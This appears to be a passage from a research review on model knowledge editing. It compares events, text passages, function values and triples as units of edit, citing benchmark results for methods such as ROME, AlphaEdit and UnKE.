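Liu and colleagues propose stating each edit as an event, whose description implies what stays true. They had GPT-3.5 discard about 7,000 CounterFact records that could not come true in the future and write an event for each of the other 15,157. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda plays the violin professionally until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. They tested 500 events with five questions each. The event does not answer one of the five, such as how many hours Yasuda practises every day, and the right response to that question is "I don't know".

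Models usually answered with more certainty when the prompt contained the event than when it contained only the fact. This also held for questions written from the triple alone, so the extra answers in the event text don't fully explain it. Writing events into the weights was much harder. On an automatic scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the answerable questions scored 0.35 for consistency with the event before editing, 0.34 after ROME and 0.74 with the event in the prompt. ROME can't take an event as input, so GPT-3.5 first split each event into triples. One of these, (Toko Yasuda, devoted, hours of practice), is hard to test as a fact.

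Peng and colleagues define the scope of an event more explicitly. Their dataset, ELKEN, covers 16 types of event with factual consequences, including transfers. Three annotators listed which of 81 Wikidata relations each type of event changes for everyone involved, which in a transfer means the player and both clubs. The edited model has to give the new answer to every question in this scope and its old answer to all others. The control questions are about the same people and organisations as the event, so they test the subject's other attributes, which CounterFact does not test.

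Even with the event in its prompt, GPT-4 answered only 73.5% of the factual questions correctly and got every question right for 39.0% of events. It did worse when the right answer was "unknown" (63.6%) than when it was a specific entity (79.9%). Some questions also required background knowledge, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. GPT-4 recalled 95.7% of that knowledge but answered only 62.0% of those questions correctly. On the control questions, 56.9% of its answers stayed the same.

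He and colleagues later used GPT-4o to split ELKEN's events into triples to test weight-editing methods. When applied to a single event, AlphaEdit raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the affected questions from 7.1% to 14.6%, while the retrieval baseline SCR reached 43.6%. AlphaEdit also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 56.7% to 40.6%. Weight-editing methods also have trouble with the consequences of a single triple, so these results aren't evidence against using events as the unit. They do show that stating an edit as an event helps little if the editing method needs it split into triples.

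Events have two weaknesses as a unit. First, an event's scope is still a matter of judgement, which is why Peng and colleagues pooled the lists from their three annotators. More than half of ELKEN's questions are about likely trends, such as whether Inter Milan will sell more tickets, and no list of such trends could be complete. Second, many edits don't correspond to an event. For example, correcting a model that gets Namibia's capital wrong involves no event in Namibia.

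### Passages of text

News comes as text, so an editor who could write a whole article into a model wouldn't need to extract its triples or events. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the same update as a triple, as a passage containing that triple, and as all the triples that ChatGPT extracted from the passage. The table shows the share of successful edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, with passages written by ChatGPT.

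| Method | Triple | Passage | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.0% | 17.9% | 21.2% |
| ROME | 99.6% | – | 16.7% |
| New information in the prompt | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% |

Poor extraction explains only some of the failures. In a sample of 100 failed MEMIT edits, the extracted triples were incomplete or ambiguous in 22. In the other 78, the triples were adequate, but the model gave the old answer or an irrelevant one.

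The drop was even larger for real updates, where the passages came from Wikipedia. LoRA's success rate fell from 91.5% with triples to 5.2% with passages, and ROME's fell from 99.6% to 2.3% with extracted triples. The reversal curse may explain part of the drop. The question asks who heads the British government, but the passage is a biography of Sunak and goes from the person to the office.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, take a long written answer to a question as the unit. Their method, UnKE, changes what the model computes at the question's last token so that the model produces the whole new answer. After the edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced the text almost word for word, with an overlap score (ROUGE-L) of 98.7 out of 100, which fell to 77.7 when they reworded the question. But the edited model could not use much of what the text contained. Its accuracy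 on questions about individual facts was only 42.5%, compared with 94.6% when the text was in the prompt.

Stating an edit as a passage also makes it less clear what the editor asked for. Sunak's biography gives his date of birth and nationality as well as his office. If the test covers only the office, the passage amounts to an edit to a single triple, surrounded by distracting material. If the test covers everything in the passage, the request includes changes that the editor may not have wanted, and it is unclear which answers should count as unrelated.

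### One value of a function

Another option is to keep the triple but treat its relation as a function. The edit then changes one value and holds the others fixed:

club(Messi) = Inter Milan

club(x) stays the same for every other player x

This unit combines the triple and CounterFact's neighbourhood test with a requirement on how the model represents the new value. After the model processes "the club that Messi plays for", it should have a hidden state that later layers can use as they would use "Inter Milan" in a text. The league would then follow from league(club(Messi)), so nobody would have to list it as a separate change.

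Shi's training method comes close to this unit. Models trained with it answer two-hop questions better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which supports specifying the form of the value as well as the word the model should output.

The unit fits some facts badly. Prince has several siblings, so "sibling of" isn't a single-valued function, and a player's club depends on the date as well as the player. The captaincy of Inter Miami belongs to a different function and needs its own edit. Holding club(x) fixed for other players also doesn't ensure that Messi's other attributes stay the same. Because the definition refers to hidden states, a test of it has to specify a layer and can't score a method that leaves the new fact in the prompt. A purely behavioural test avoids both problems.

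### Instructions and tests

The units make different assumptions about how separate facts are. The table compares them on the four claims about separate facts.

| Unit | Each fact has its own place in the weights | One fact can change while others stay | One copy serves every use | It is clear what counts as one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | Not needed | Needed | Needed if consequences should follow | Needed |
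| Event | Not needed | Needed only for the group of changes | Needed | Needed for the event's scope |
| Passage | Not needed | Needed only for the group of changes | Needed | Needed once someone tests it |
| Function value | Not needed, but the value must appear at a definite point in the computation | Needed | Needed | Needed, with one value per subject |

With larger units, it matters less whether a single fact can be changed alone, but the edit relies more on the model applying the new information in other contexts. Models do this badly after current weight edits, which helps explain why the larger units score so poorly.

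Triples are easiest to justify as tests, because a question with a short answer is easy to score and asking it requires no assumptions about how the model stores facts. The rival proposals also rely on similar questions. Peng and colleagues turn an event's factual scope into triples before they score it, and Deng and colleagues discovered that their model was mostly reciting only by asking it about single facts.

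An editor can therefore state a change in whatever form suits that change and test it with a list of triples. For Messi's transfer, the list would give his new club and league, mark Inter Miami's captain as unknown, and keep his birthplace the same. It would also date his time at each club, so that Inter Miami stays the right answer for 2024. The test would repeat the questions in reverse and in each language the model's users speak.
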